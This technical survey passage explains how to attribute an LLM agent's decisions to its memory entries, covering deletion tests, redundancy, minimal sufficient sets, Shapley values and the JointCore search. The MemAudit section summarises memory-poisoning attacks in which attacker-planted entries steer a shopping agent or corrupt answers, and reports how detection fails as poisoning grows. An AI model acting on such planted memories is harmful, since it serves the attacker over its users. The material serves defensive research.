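| Redundancy | act | pass / fail | pass / pass | fail / fail |
| Conjunction | act | fail / pass | pass / pass | fail / fail |
| Threshold, two of three | act | fail / fail | pass / pass | fail / fail |
| Exclusive-or | don't act | fail / pass | pass / fail | pass / fail |
| Cancellation | don't act | a: fail / fail; b: pass / pass | pass / fail | pass / fail |

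The pair passes both tests under redundancy, conjunction and the threshold rule, so distinguishing these cases requires testing each entry alone as well. A redundant entry passes only the keep-only test, and an entry in a conjunction passes only the delete-only test. Under the threshold rule, a single entry fails both tests, so a tester who tried only single entries would dismiss all three approvals as irrelevant.

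In the last two rows, the agent decides to do nothing, as it would with an empty memory, so the irrelevant entries pass the keep-only test. Under exclusive-or, deleting either button press changes the decision, but deleting both leaves it unchanged.

The last column needs no extra replays, because deleting the rest is the same replay as keeping only the pair, and deleting the pair is the same replay as keeping only the rest. So a subset passes one test exactly when its complement fails the other.

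Subrahmanyam and Choudhary built their benchmark from nine patterns of this kind. In one, a single designated record is enough. In five, the agent needs every supporting record, though the tasks differ in other ways, such as whether they include a decoy that looks more relevant than the real evidence. The remaining three allow alternatives: any one record, any half of the records, or either of two complete groups. The exclusive-or tasks are among the five, because a missing flag could be on or off, so the agent needs all the flags. Under all nine rules, adding a record never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the benchmark doesn't cover cancellation.

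### Why deleting one entry at a time can miss everything

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary prove that single deletions can give every entry a score of zero even when the decision depends entirely on memory. The argument takes four steps:

1. Let R be a group of k entries, with k at least 2. The agent acts if its memory contains at least one of them, and otherwise doesn't.
2. Full memory contains all k, so the agent acts.
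3. Delete any one entry of R. At least k − 1 ≥ 1 of the others remain, so the agent still acts, and the deleted entry has an effect of 0.
4. Delete all of R, and the agent no longer acts.

In one worked example, an agent handles an order with 16 records in memory. One record validates an authorisation channel, another validates an alternative channel, and the other 14 are distractors. Deleting any single record leaves the decision unchanged, so a method that keeps only the records whose individual deletion changes the decision keeps nothing, and the agent can't act on an empty memory.

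The proposition does not quite cover the refund case, because neither m1 nor m2 is sufficient alone. Their single-deletion scores are still zero because m3 remains.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove a version for graded scores. Suppose that two memories each make an agent's answer worse by an amount Δ, and that having both is no worse than having one. Deleting just one of them then has no effect. They therefore use the Shapley value from game theory, which is the average change in score when an entry is added, taken over all orders of adding the entries to an empty memory. Whichever harmful memory is added first causes the whole loss, so each gets −Δ/2. In a group of r redundant memories, each gets −Δ/r.

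For the refund, the Shapley values are 2/3 for m3 and 1/6 each for m1 and m2. Unlike temporal gains, these values don't depend on the order of the entries, but they don't show how entries combine. Two redundant entries get 1/2 each, and so do two entries that work only together. A second quantity, which Yang and colleagues use for diagnosis, separates the two cases. With v(S) for the score with memory S, the interaction between a and b is

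v(S with a and b) − v(S with a) − v(S with b) + v(S)

where S contains neither. Score 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it doesn't. With the irrelevant entries as S, the interaction is −1 for redundancy and +1 for conjunction. Cancellation also gives −1, so the sign needs checking against the four separate results. For two of three approvals, the interaction between a and b is +1 when c is absent and −1 when c is present, which means that even the type of interaction can depend on what else is in memory.

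#### How much this matters in practice

Yang and colleagues tested deleting one record at a time in 745 cases where they had planted false records among an agent's memories of long conversations. In one case, two false records that paraphrased each other put a trip to Italy in January 2023, although it took place in December. The researchers kept a redundant pair only if each false record alone was enough to keep the answer wrong, and a joint pair only if each was harmless alone.

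Deleting the records flagged by single-deletion tests restored the right answer in 87.2% of the cases with one false record, but in only 6.3% of the 285 cases with a redundant pair. The overall rate of 56.8% implies a rate of about 92% for the 85 cases with a joint pair, where removing either record is enough. The paper's method, based on Shapley values, restored the right answer in 68.4% of the redundant cases. The selection of cases made the 6.3% nearly inevitable. The result therefore confirms that single deletions can miss redundant records with a real model, but it doesn't indicate how often agents encounter such records.

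Nobody seems to have measured how often entries in an agent's memory back each other up, and Subrahmanyam and Choudhary say that their benchmark can't estimate it. Long documents offer a rough comparison. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) annotated 145 questions with answers on a single page and found that 30 of the answers rested on a fact with a copy elsewhere. An existing attribution benchmark, built by masking parts of a page and discarding ambiguous cases, had kept 68% of the questions without a copy but only 37% of those with one. A method could therefore score well on such a benchmark partly because many of the questions with redundant facts had been removed.

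*One Fact, Many Places* also defines a measure that would work for memory. The *redundancy effect* is the share of answers, out of those that are correct with the full input, that stay correct when one copy of the fact is masked but become wrong when all copies are masked. Masking only one copy would not reveal that these answers depend on the fact.

### Minimal sufficient sets and the deletions that break them

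The refund has two minimal sufficient sets, {m1, m2} and {m3}. The smallest deletions that stop it are {m1, m3} and {m2, m3}. Each removes m3 and one entry from {m1, m2}, so neither sufficient set remains complete.

The same relation holds for any agent whose decision stays the same when other entries are added to a sufficient set. For such an agent, a subset passes the delete-only test exactly when it contains at least one entry from every minimal sufficient set.

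- If some minimal sufficient set has no entry in S, that set is still complete after the deletion. It produces the decision alone, and the other remaining entries can't overturn it, so S fails.
- If S has an entry from every minimal sufficient set, none of them is complete any more. The remaining entries can't be sufficient, because any sufficient collection contains a minimal sufficient set. The decision changes, and S passes.

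*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) proves the corresponding theorem for classifiers, building on Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faults. Its "why" explanations are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee a prediction, and its "why not" explanations are minimal sets of features whose values must be free to change for the prediction to change. Each "why" explanation is a minimal set that contains at least one feature from every "why not" explanation, and vice versa. For the refund, a subset therefore passes the keep-only test exactly when it contains at least one entry from each of {m1, m3} and {m2, m3}.

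It follows, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states, that a feature appears in some minimal sufficient set exactly when it appears in some minimal decision-changing set. Either list therefore identifies every entry that can matter. In the refund case, both lists contain m1, m2 and m3 but not the other three entries.

#### An example from forgetting

In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) apply this relation to agents that a user has asked to forget something. They wrote 456 fictional secrets into long conversations and marked, for each secret, the messages that state it and every minimal combination of other messages that implies it. A deletion succeeds only if it removes all the direct statements and at least one message from each combination.

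A secret has 15.7 minimal sufficient sets on average, drawn from about eight messages. The model that checked the data could not recover a secret from any one of those messages alone, but it recovered 96% to 99% of the secrets from the messages together. Deleting the right messages breaks every sufficient set for a secret, which takes three deletions on average and at most five.

In the paper's case study, a user wants the assistant to forget that the company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife. The secret follows from four links: the hiring, the firm's ownership, the marriage and the husband's job. Two messages support each link, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 minimal sufficient sets. When a language model chose what to delete from 20 candidates, it removed two of the eight messages, but they belonged to different links. Each link still had at least one message, so the secret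 remained recoverable. With 50 candidates, the model deleted both messages about the marriage, and the secret could no longer be derived.

Testers can also miss redundancy because retrieval fails to return the surviving entries. When Zhang and colleagues deleted only the direct statements and objects derived from them, a system that stores and retrieves individual messages answered 57% to 60% of the questions about the secrets. The same models answered 96% to 99% when they received the surviving evidence directly. So even if deleting entries changes a decision, the store may still support the original decision, and a differently worded query might retrieve the remaining evidence.

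### When an added entry can overturn the decision

The relation between the two tests depends on the assumption that added entries never destroy sufficiency. To see it fail, add another entry to the refund agent's retrieved set:

- m8: the payment provider has flagged this account for fraud

Suppose the flag stops a refund based on premium status, but a manager's approval overrides the flag. With full memory the agent pays, because of m3. The keep-only test still gives the same two minimal sufficient sets, {m1, m2} and {m3}, since neither contains the flag. The deletions no longer match them:

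| Entries deleted | Relevant entries left | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| none | m1, m2, m3, m8 | refund |
| m3 | m1, m2, m8 | no refund |
| m3 and m8 | m1, m2 | refund |

Deleting m3 stops the agent from issuing the refund, even though both entries of the minimal sufficient set {m1, m2} are still in memory. So m3 passes the delete-only test without belonging to every minimal sufficient set. If m8 is deleted as well, the agent issues the refund again.

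If a subset shares at least one entry with every minimal sufficient set, deleting it always changes the decision, because the remaining entries contain no sufficient set. Only the converse, that any subset whose deletion changes the decision shares an entry with every minimal sufficient set, needs the assumption.

A stricter definition of sufficiency restores the full relation. Ignatiev and colleagues call a set of feature values sufficient only if it guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. For memory, this means that S must preserve the decision both alone and together with any selection of the remaining entries. By this standard {m1, m2} isn't sufficient, because adding m8 changes the decision, and {m3} is the only minimal sufficient set. In the matching form of the delete-only test, S passes if deleting S *or some part of it* changes the decision. {m3, m8} correctly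 passes this test, because deleting m3 alone is enough.

To establish the stricter standard for m3 in a memory of seven entries, the tester has to replay the agent with each of the 64 selections of the other six, several times each if the agent is noisy. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025), which trains classifiers to produce their own sufficient subsets, distinguishes three levels of sufficiency that suggest tests with fewer replays. A subset can be sufficient against one fixed replacement for everything else, against replacements drawn at random, or against every replacement in some range, which the method approximates by searching for the most damaging one. An ordinary keep-only test is at the first level. For memory, a tester can reach the second by adding random selections of the other entries to the offered subset, and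 can approach the third by first adding the entries most likely to contradict it, such as warnings, corrections and newer rules.

Real models can also break the assumption without any explicit contradiction. Zhang and colleagues note that deleting more messages doesn't always make a secret harder to recover, because the model may respond differently to the context that remains. The relation therefore helps in choosing which groups to test, but replays still have to confirm the result.

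### A subset that passes both tests and still misleads

With the original six entries, one possible explanation of the refund is {m1, m3}, which record that the customer is premium and that a manager approved the refund. This explanation passes both tests. The agent pays when it has only these two entries, because m3 is sufficient by itself. It doesn't pay when they are deleted, because m2 does nothing without m1.

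The explanation, which cites premium status (m1) and a manager's approval, is still misleading. In the keep-only test, m1 contributes nothing. In the delete-only test, removing m1 matters only because it disables m2, the rule that premium refunds need no approval, and the explanation omits m2. A reader would probably infer that the agent needed both premium status and a manager's approval, when either route was enough.

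The *NESS test* from legal theory, which Hart and Honoré first described and Wright developed, identifies all three relevant entries. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. Both m1 and m2 qualify as elements of {m1, m2}, and m3 qualifies alone. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) explains that Wright calls this weak necessity because the outcome might have occurred anyway through another sufficient set. Under the more familiar "but-for" test, a condition is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it. That test identifies no cause of the refund, for the same reason that single deletions identify none.

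*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) objects that the NESS test never defines "sufficient". If someone is poisoned, it is unclear whether the sufficient set must also include the fact that the victim wasn't immune. The keep-only test partly resolves this for agent memory, because everything outside the memory stays fixed and the set can contain only memory entries. But as the fraud flag example showed, the tester must still decide whether a sufficient set has to remain sufficient when other entries are added.

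Three more replays expose the problem with {m1, m3}. Keeping only m3 preserves the refund, so m1 isn't needed for sufficiency. Deleting only m3 also preserves the refund, so m1 is needed for the delete-only pass. Keeping only m1 produces no refund, so m1 isn't enough alone. If added entries never destroy sufficiency, m1 must have a partner outside the offered subset. The agent pays when it has m1, m2, m4, m5 and m6, but stops paying when the tester removes m1, so some minimal sufficient set contains m1 but not m3. Because m1 isn't enough alone, that set must also contain an entry the explanation left out. Removing m2, m4, m5 and m6 in turn from the memory without m3 identifies m2 as the partner.

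### Redundancy in poisoned memory

The *MemAudit* study provides a test of single deletions on agents with harmful entries in their memory. Tan and colleagues start from a harmful event that has already happened and try to find the stored entries responsible. An attacker had introduced those entries through ordinary use of the agent, without access to the store. For a query q with harmful output y, each retrieved entry mᵢ gets the score

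h(q, y) − h(q, f(q, R(q, M \ {mᵢ})))

Here M is the store, R the retrieval step and f the agent. The function h is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The tester only deletes entries, one at a time, then retrieves again and replays the query. An entry scores 1 if the harm disappears when it is deleted. The tester adds up the scores over all the harmful events and permanently removes nothing until the scoring is finished, so early deletions can't affect later scores. But this also means that every entry is judged with all the others in place, so redundant entries score zero.

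Tan and colleagues combine the deletion score with a structural score that flags entries inconsistent with similar ones in the store, then remove the entries with the highest combined scores. In the question-answering setting, poisoned entries made up 20% of the store and led the agent to answer certain questions wrongly. In the agent setting, they made up 15% of the store and steered a shopping agent to buy a particular product on a simulated website, in episodes of up to 15 steps. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

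| Setting | Model | Before removal | After, deletion score alone | After, both scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | GPT-4o | 70.0% | 32.0% | 0% |
| Questions | GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 34.0% | 0% |
| Questions | DeepSeek | 70.0% | 28.0% | 10.0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 83.3% | 48.3% | 0% |
| Shopping | GPT-4o-mini | 80.0% | 46.1% | 0% |
| Shopping | DeepSeek | 80.0% | 45.6% | 0% |

The deletion score is informative, since removing the same number of entries at random left the attacks about as successful as before. But used alone, it missed enough poisoned entries that 28% to 48% of attacks still succeeded. Redundancy is a likely reason, though the study didn't test whether the missed entries were backing each other up.

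The combined score's near-perfect results depend on giving the deletion score a weight of 0.6. Between 24% and 36% of attacks still succeeded with a weight of 0.4, and between 19% and 40% with a weight of 0.8. This optimum is narrow and was found on the same tasks as the main results, so it may not carry over to other stores.

Both scores failed when poisoned entries became more common. In the question-answering setting, attack success after removal was 0% for all three models when 20% of the store was poisoned, but 40% to 70% when 25% was poisoned and 90% to 100% when 50% was. (The 0% for DeepSeek conflicts with the main results, which give 10% for the same share.) In the shopping setting, attack success after removal rose from 0% with 15% of the store poisoned to between 80% and 87% with 24% poisoned. Tan and colleagues explain that removing one poisoned entry has little effect when others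 support the same behaviour, and that entries that agree with each other no longer look anomalous. They suggest rolling back or cleaning the whole store in such cases.

The redundancy proposition predicts this pattern, but the experiment can't isolate the effect of redundancy. Entries are deleted from the store, so retrieval may also replace one poisoned entry with another, which becomes more likely as the share of poisoned entries rises. The paper also gives only one attack rate before removal for each model, not one for each share, so we can't tell how much removal helped when the share was high.

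### Testing and reporting groups

A tester who has run only single deletions should compare them with a replay on an empty memory. If no single deletion changes the decision but emptying the memory does, there must be more than one way for memory to produce it, provided that added entries never destroy sufficiency. The tester should then delete entries in groups. Testing every group quickly becomes impractical, and search procedures can reduce the work, but the content of the entries usually suggests where to start:

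- copies and paraphrases of one fact
- different entries that would each justify the same action
- a rule together with the facts that make it apply
- a warning or correction together with the entry it contradicts

When a subset passes both tests, its parts still need checking, as {m1, m3} showed. The tester should drop each entry from the subset in turn and repeat both tests. If dropping an entry changes neither result, the entry may be padding, but it may also belong to one of several sufficient sets inside the subset, as m1 does in {m1, m2, m3}. To find out which, the tester can first delete m3 from memory. Deleting m1 as well then stops the refund, but deleting an irrelevant entry such as m4 doesn't. If adding entries never destroys sufficiency, an entry that matters only for the delete-only test is either sufficient alone or has a partner outside the subset. Keeping only that entry shows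 which is true.

Where several minimal sufficient sets exist, the explanation should list them separately. For the refund, one set is premium status with the no-approval rule, and the other is the manager's approval alone. The explanation should also state that stopping the refund requires removing the approval and at least one of the other two entries. Merging the sets into {m1, m2, m3} gives a subset that passes both tests but hides that there were two independent grounds. Listing only one set hides the other. Someone shown only the first set might correct the premium record to prevent such refunds, but the agent would still pay this one.

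Long lists can often be shortened by describing their structure. For the secret about the hired firm, the 16 minimal sufficient sets are the ways to choose one message from each of four links, and the smallest deletions remove both messages from any one link.

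## Searching for a subset that preserves the decision

A tester who has no explanation to check, or who suspects that the offered one contains padding, needs to find a small subset that passes the keep-only test. The refund agent has six entries and therefore 2⁶ = 64 subsets, so a tester could try them all. But each extra entry doubles the number of subsets. Sixteen entries have 65,536 subsets, and 64 entries have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If the agent is noisy, each subset needs several replays.

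No shortcut works for every agent. An agent could in principle make the same decision only with its full memory or with one arbitrary subset, and a tester could find that subset only by luck. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) proves a similar result for a related problem, in which an agent must sort its possible histories into a limited number of memory states and choose one action for each state. Deciding whether some sorting keeps the loss in decision quality below a given limit is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. Practical searches therefore stop at a subset from which no single entry can be removed without changing the decision, even if a smaller sufficient subset exists.

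### Deleting one entry at a time

The simplest search deletes one entry at a time from the full memory, restoring each before deleting the next, and keeps only the entries whose deletion changed the decision. This takes n evaluations for n entries. An *evaluation* compares the decision on one reduced memory with the full-memory decision, however many replays that takes. For the refund, the search returns an empty set because deleting either the manager's approval or the premium rule leaves the other in memory, which is enough to preserve the decision.

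Backward deletion avoids this by making each successful deletion permanent:

1. Start with the retained set S equal to the full memory V.
2. Choose an entry that has not been tried, and replay the decision with S minus that entry.
3. If the decision is the same as with full memory, remove the entry from S. Otherwise, keep it.
4. Stop after trying every entry.

This also takes n evaluations. The retained set preserves the decision at every step, so the final set does too. If the tester tries deleting the refund agent's entries in the order m1 to m6, the first two deletions succeed because m3 is still there, the deletion of m3 fails, and the other three succeed. The result is {m3}. If the tester tries deleting m3 first, that deletion succeeds, m1 and m2 then have to stay, and the result is {m1, m2}. Both results are minimal sufficient sets, and the order alone determines which one the tester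 finds.

If adding entries never destroys sufficiency, a single pass of deletions always leaves a minimal set. An entry stays only if removing it changed the decision, and later deletions can't make that entry unnecessary. Without that assumption, the final set can include unnecessary entries. Suppose an agent pays when it has a manager's approval, unless memory contains a fraud flag and no note clearing it. Starting with all three entries, a tester who tries removing the note first has to keep it, because the agent wouldn't pay with the flag uncleared. The tester can then remove the flag but not the approval. The final set contains the approval and the note, even though the note is unnecessary without the flag. A second pass would remove the note.

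Carter and colleagues use a more thorough version to find their sufficient input subsets. At each step, they try removing each remaining feature and permanently remove the one whose loss leaves the model's output highest. They continue until no features are left, even if the output falls below the decision threshold, because it may rise again. Then they restore features in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the output reaches the threshold. Removing any single feature from the resulting set drops the output below the threshold, even when adding features can destroy sufficiency.

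The disadvantage is that the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of features. For six memory entries, the first pass takes 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 evaluations, or 420 replays at 20 per evaluation. The agent's decision rate can serve as the output score, but a rate from a few replays may not rank the candidates reliably.

Carter and colleagues then hide the set they found and search the remaining features for another, repeating this until what remains no longer supports the decision. For the refund, this would find both {m3} and {m1, m2}. But it misses sets that overlap with one already found. If an agent needs two of three approvals, the search finds one pair and stops, because the third approval isn't enough alone.

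Carter and colleagues also explain why they don't start with an empty subset and add the most useful feature at each step. Features that work only together appear useless when the search starts. If the refund agent had no m3, for example, adding either m1 or m2 to an empty memory would have no effect, so the search could not rank either above the customer's email preference.

### Deleting groups of entries

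When most entries are irrelevant, removing them in blocks saves evaluations. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) uses this method to shorten the lists of worked examples in prompts. It traces the method to *delta debugging*, an algorithm that Zeller and Hildebrandt introduced to isolate the minimal cause of a program failure.

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary adapt delta debugging to agent memory in a procedure called JointCore:

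1. Put all the entries into one ordered group, and put that group in a queue.
2. Take the group at the front of the queue, and replay the decision with the retained set minus that group.
3. If the decision is unchanged, delete the whole group.
4. If the decision changes and the group has more than one entry, split it in half and send both halves to the back of the queue. If it has only one entry, keep that entry.
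5. Stop when the queue is empty or the budget runs out.

The retained set preserves the decision at every step of the search, so a search that runs out of budget still returns a sufficient subset, though it may be larger than needed.

Their example has eight entries, d1 to d4 and e1 to e4, and ends with {e1, e2}. If the decision requires both of those entries and nothing else, the search runs as follows:

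| Evaluation | Group tested | Entries left | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all eight | none | changes | split |
| 2 | d1 to d4 | e1 to e4 | same | delete |
| 3 | e1 to e4 | none | changes | split |
| 4 | e1, e2 | e3, e4 | changes | split |
| 5 | e3, e4 | e1, e2 | same | delete |
| 6 | e1 | e2 | changes | keep |
| 7 | e2 | e1 | changes | keep |

Backward deletion would take eight evaluations. JointCore takes seven, or six if the tester saves the results, because evaluations 1 and 3 both use an empty memory.

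Repeatedly halving n entries gives n groups of one and n − 1 larger groups, so JointCore never needs more than 2n − 1 evaluations. It reaches this limit when no group of two or more entries can be deleted, and then it needs nearly twice as many evaluations as backward deletion. The order of the entries therefore matters. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary put the entries that look least relevant first, where they form large blocks that can be deleted together. They put the four most relevant entries last, in decreasing order of cost, so the search tries to remove the higher-cost ones first.

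In an example with two interchangeable authorisation channels and 14 distractors, JointCore kept one channel's record after nine evaluations, and backward deletion kept the same record after 16. Neither result shows that the other channel would also have been enough.

#### Searching with a noisy agent

These guarantees assume that the agent always makes the same decision from the same memory. If it doesn't, the search can permanently delete a needed entry because the agent happened to repeat its decision in one replay. Suppose the agent still issues the refund in 10% of replays after losing everything that justifies it. If the search tests five deletions that it should reject, using one replay for each, it will wrongly accept at least one about 41% of the time.

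Requiring the original decision in at least four of five replays reduces the chance of accepting a deletion that removes a reason to about 1 in 2,000 per comparison. If the agent normally makes the decision in 90% of replays, the same rule would reject a harmless deletion about 8% of the time. That error is less serious because it only leaves unnecessary memories in the subset. The tester should also compare every reduced memory with full memory, as JointCore does, and not with the previous retained set, because small losses could otherwise add up to a large one.

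### JointCoreBench with a known rule

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary compared the searches on JointCoreBench, their set of synthetic tasks. The tasks cover six kinds of workflow (orders, access control, software deployment, calendars, databases and file debugging), and each follows one of nine rules. The last column of the table is derived from these rules and shows what a tester would keep after deleting single entries from full memory.

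| Family | A subset is sufficient if it contains | Kept by single deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | one designated record | that record |
| Redundant OR | any supporting record | nothing |
| Synergistic AND | every supporting record | all of them |
| XOR | every on/off flag | all of them |
| Threshold | at least half of the supporting records | nothing |
| Multiple minimum sets | every record for either of two channels | nothing |
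| Proxy-confounded | every supporting record, but not the more relevant-looking decoy | all of them |
| Delayed state | every record of a change in state | all of them |
| Stale-policy conjunction | the current authorisation, its support and the outdated policy | all of them |

The exact stage used the known rule to evaluate every subset, so any mistake came from the search and not from a model. Each task had 8, 16, 32 or 64 records, of which two or four were supporting. Crossing these settings with the nine families, the six workflows, four workflow labels and four sets of random seeds gave 6,912 conditions. Each record had an assigned cost, and the aim was to find the lowest-cost sufficient subset.

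| Method | Sufficient subset | Cheapest sufficient subset | Mean evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random records | 16.2% | 0.1% | 0 |
| Four most relevant records | 94.4% | 22.2% | 0 |
| Single deletions from full memory | 66.7% | 66.7% | 30.00 |
| Backward deletion | 100% | 100% | 30.00 |
| JointCore | 100% | 100% | 11.13 |

Single deletions scored 66.7% because they work in six of the nine families. They also appeared to save the most memory, 90.0% of the total against 87.8% for the true optimum, but only because they returned empty sets in the other three families. Savings therefore mean little unless the tester also checks that the subset is sufficient.

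JointCore's advantage over backward deletion grows with the size of the memory. With 8 records, JointCore used 8.11 evaluations on average, slightly more than backward deletion's 8. With 16 records it used 10.12, and with 64 it used 14.14, compared with 64 for backward deletion. Each doubling of the memory added only about two evaluations because the extra records were mostly irrelevant and could be deleted in one block. This saving relies on a good relevance ranking. The benchmark generates its own relevance scores, and the four highest-scoring records nearly always contained the required evidence. A real retrieval system might scatter the needed records among the others, and JointCore would then need many more splits.

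An earlier version of JointCore that did not order entries by cost used slightly fewer evaluations (10.96) but missed the lowest-cost subset in 6.7% of conditions.

### JointCoreBench with language models as judges

In the second stage, each task had 16 records, and four language models each made decisions on 432 tasks. JointCore and backward deletion both preserved every decision the models made with full memory. In the table, "evidence kept" is the share of final subsets with evidential sufficiency, and each pair of figures lists JointCore first, then backward deletion.

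| Model | Correct with full memory | Evidence kept | Cheapest subset | JointCore's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 98.8% | 58.6% / 54.4% | 46.5% / 38.2% | 9.97 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 87.5% | 84.5% / 80.8% | 57.2% / 49.3% | 10.70 |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 84.7% | 66.0% / 64.4% | 40.3% / 29.6% | 9.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.3% | 70.6% / 71.3% | 58.3% / 55.1% | 10.87 |

Backward deletion always needed 16 queries, while JointCore averaged 10.28. Across the four models, JointCore found the cheapest subset in an average of 50.6% of tasks and backward deletion in 43.1%. Both had found it every time in the exact stage, so the shortfall comes from the models' judgements of reduced memories rather than the search procedures.

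Models had particular trouble with decoys. In the proxy-confounded family, where a decoy record looks more relevant than the real evidence, only 54.2% of final subsets kept the required evidence, whichever search produced them. JointCore's advantage in finding the cheapest subset was largest in the tasks with two sufficient groups (18.2 percentage points) and the exclusive-or tasks (12.5 points). This may be because fewer queries give the model fewer chances to approve a bad deletion, but the study doesn't test this.

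#### Changing the removal method and the answer labels

The main experiment replaced omitted values with the word "UNKNOWN" and had the models answer yes or no. Subrahmanyam and Choudhary then retested the selected subsets on 108 of the tasks for each model, using other removal methods and answer labels. The figures below are task success rates.

| Model and change | JointCore | Backward deletion |
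|---|---|---|
| Gemma, changed values | 82.4% | 86.1% |
| Llama, physical deletion | 70.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama, names of actions | 71.3% | 74.1% |
| Llama, letters A and B | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Mistral, names of actions | 59.3% | 56.5% |
| Mistral, letters A and B | 52.8% | 54.6% |

The ranking of the two searches changes from row to row, but the gaps are only two to four tasks out of 108, so they are weak evidence that either search is better under a particular removal method. The labels had a clearer effect, with Llama succeeding on 11 more of the JointCore subsets when it chose between A and B than when it chose between action names. A subset found under one answer format may therefore do noticeably better or worse under another.

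Under the protocol, a model falls back to its full memory if the ranking is inconsistent between action names and letters. This happened with Mistral and Llama, so the final memory saving was zero for two of the four models.

Subrahmanyam and Choudhary acknowledge that the benchmark's six workflows share one template and that each task contains only one judgement and one final action, so the results provide little evidence about long agent runs. The 108 tasks come from a single set of seeds. Two models ran at reduced numerical precision, and the researchers did not fix the range of model sizes in advance, so they make no claim about the effect of scale. Their cost weights are not measurements of tokens or time. They warn that deleting records of authorisation or consent to save memory could enable harmful actions, and they don't consider JointCore ready for deployment.

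### Entries that improve answers

Other methods search for memory entries by measuring how much each one improves the agent's answers. They help decide what to store or retrieve, but they can select the wrong entries for an explanation.

#### Testing entries against an empty memory

Causal Memory Intervention, the method in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, answers a question under three conditions: with no memory, with one candidate entry, and with an altered version of that entry. An automatic scorer compares each answer with the known correct one, which gives

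utility = score with the entry − score with no memory

stability = score with the entry − score with the altered entry

The method selects an entry if its utility is positive and its stability is at least zero. The stability condition rejects only entries that work better after alteration. An entry that loses its whole benefit when altered has high stability and passes, even though the paper presents stability as a check that the benefit survives alteration.

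The test set contained 87 questions about long conversations, with 89 useful entries, 348 irrelevant ones and 54 harmful ones. Causal Memory Intervention succeeded on 81.6% of the questions, compared with 78.2% for ordinary similarity search, a difference of three questions. It selected 0.94 entries per question on average, where similarity search selected three, and it never selected a harmful entry. However, the method used labels marking the harmful entries, so this last result doesn't show that it can detect them. It also needs the correct answer to score each entry, and an agent in use doesn't have it. According to the paper, a deployable version would have to predict the labels.

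Testing each entry alone misses entries that work only together, as does building a subset up from nothing. The test set had 89 useful entries for 87 questions, so few questions needed more than one entry and the results could hardly reveal this weakness.

#### Averaging over subsets

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MemLens*, measure an entry's value with other entries present. For a query q and a subset S, they define

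V(S) = score of the answer with S − score of the answer with no memory

A language model scores the answers, and each entry receives its Shapley value. To limit computation, the method groups the subsets by size and samples from each group, usually drawing 20 to 100 samples. The answers come from a small stand-in model, Qwen2.5-7B by default, rather than from the agent. An entry that helps a weak model may be unnecessary for a stronger one, so these values can't explain a stronger agent's decision without further tests.

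*Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner* (2026) runs the agent's own model, rather than a stand-in, on random subsets of the agent's stored rules. It uses success or failure on each run to compute Shapley values, which later influence retrieval.

Behnam (2026) proves in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* that such values are much harder to estimate from ordinary logs. Suppose success equals a baseline plus the values of the retrieved entries, and the agent always retrieves k entries. Adding s to every entry's value and subtracting k × s from the baseline leaves every prediction unchanged, so both sets of values fit the log equally well. More episodes don't help if each one retrieves the same number of entries. None of the 55 benchmark configurations that Behnam examined determined the value of any individual memory. Varying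 the number of retrieved entries removes this ambiguity, and a tester can do that with replay, without waiting for the right combinations to occur.

#### Deletion probes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Memory-PRM*, use deletions to train a model that manages an agent's memory. They write questions that each depend on a single passage of a conversation, delete the entry that the agent cited, then repeat the retrieval and the question. An entry gets a credit of 1.0 if deleting it turns a correct answer into a wrong one. If the answer stays correct, the entry gets at most 0.6, because it could be irrelevant or another entry could contain the same information. An entry gets −1.0 if deleting it corrects a wrong answer.

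One deletion per question is enough because the questions are built so that deleting the source passage has a large effect. In a check, deleting it made 98.7% of the answers wrong. For natural questions, Jia and colleagues estimate a typical effect of about four percentage points, which would take around 340 repetitions to detect. They report that adding the deletion results to the training signal raised accuracy on held-out conversations from 70.2% to 77.5%, so the deletions gave information that logs of retrievals and citations did not.

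Two of their shortcuts could reduce the computation needed to search for an explanation. An entry the model never read can't have affected the answer, which ruled out 74.6% of entries without any replay. The agent had also cited every entry whose deletion changed an answer, so testing only the cited entries was enough. But this check can't show whether the citations included redundant entries.

#### Randomised exposure

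Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, study entries that retrieval never finds. Deleting such an entry from the store changes nothing, so its estimated value is zero even if it would have been very useful. On two benchmarks of long conversations, this affected 54% and 67% of the entries needed to answer the questions.

Their solution is to reserve a few places in the prompt for randomly assigned entries. With 90 questions, two reserved places and 32 candidate entries, each candidate appears five or six times. The tester knows the probability of each appearance, and can use it to weight the results and fairly compare answers with and without the entry. This raised the chance of ranking a needed entry above an unneeded one from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is random guessing. Estimating the value separately for each question raised it to 0.78, but no average over past questions predicted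 an entry's value for new ones.

The original zero would have been correct for explaining a past decision, because an entry that never reached the agent didn't contribute to it, however useful the entry might have been.

#### Why answer quality is the wrong target

*Delivered, Not Used* notes that MemLens, Hindsight Memory-PRM and Causal Memory Policy all measure an entry's value by scoring answers under altered memory. But an explanation must also cover bad decisions. For example, a forged approval that leads to a refund gets a negative value, so a search for valuable entries would discard it even though it explains the refund.

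Conversely, an entry about the customer's preferred tone may improve the wording of the message and raise the score, but have no effect on whether the agent pays.

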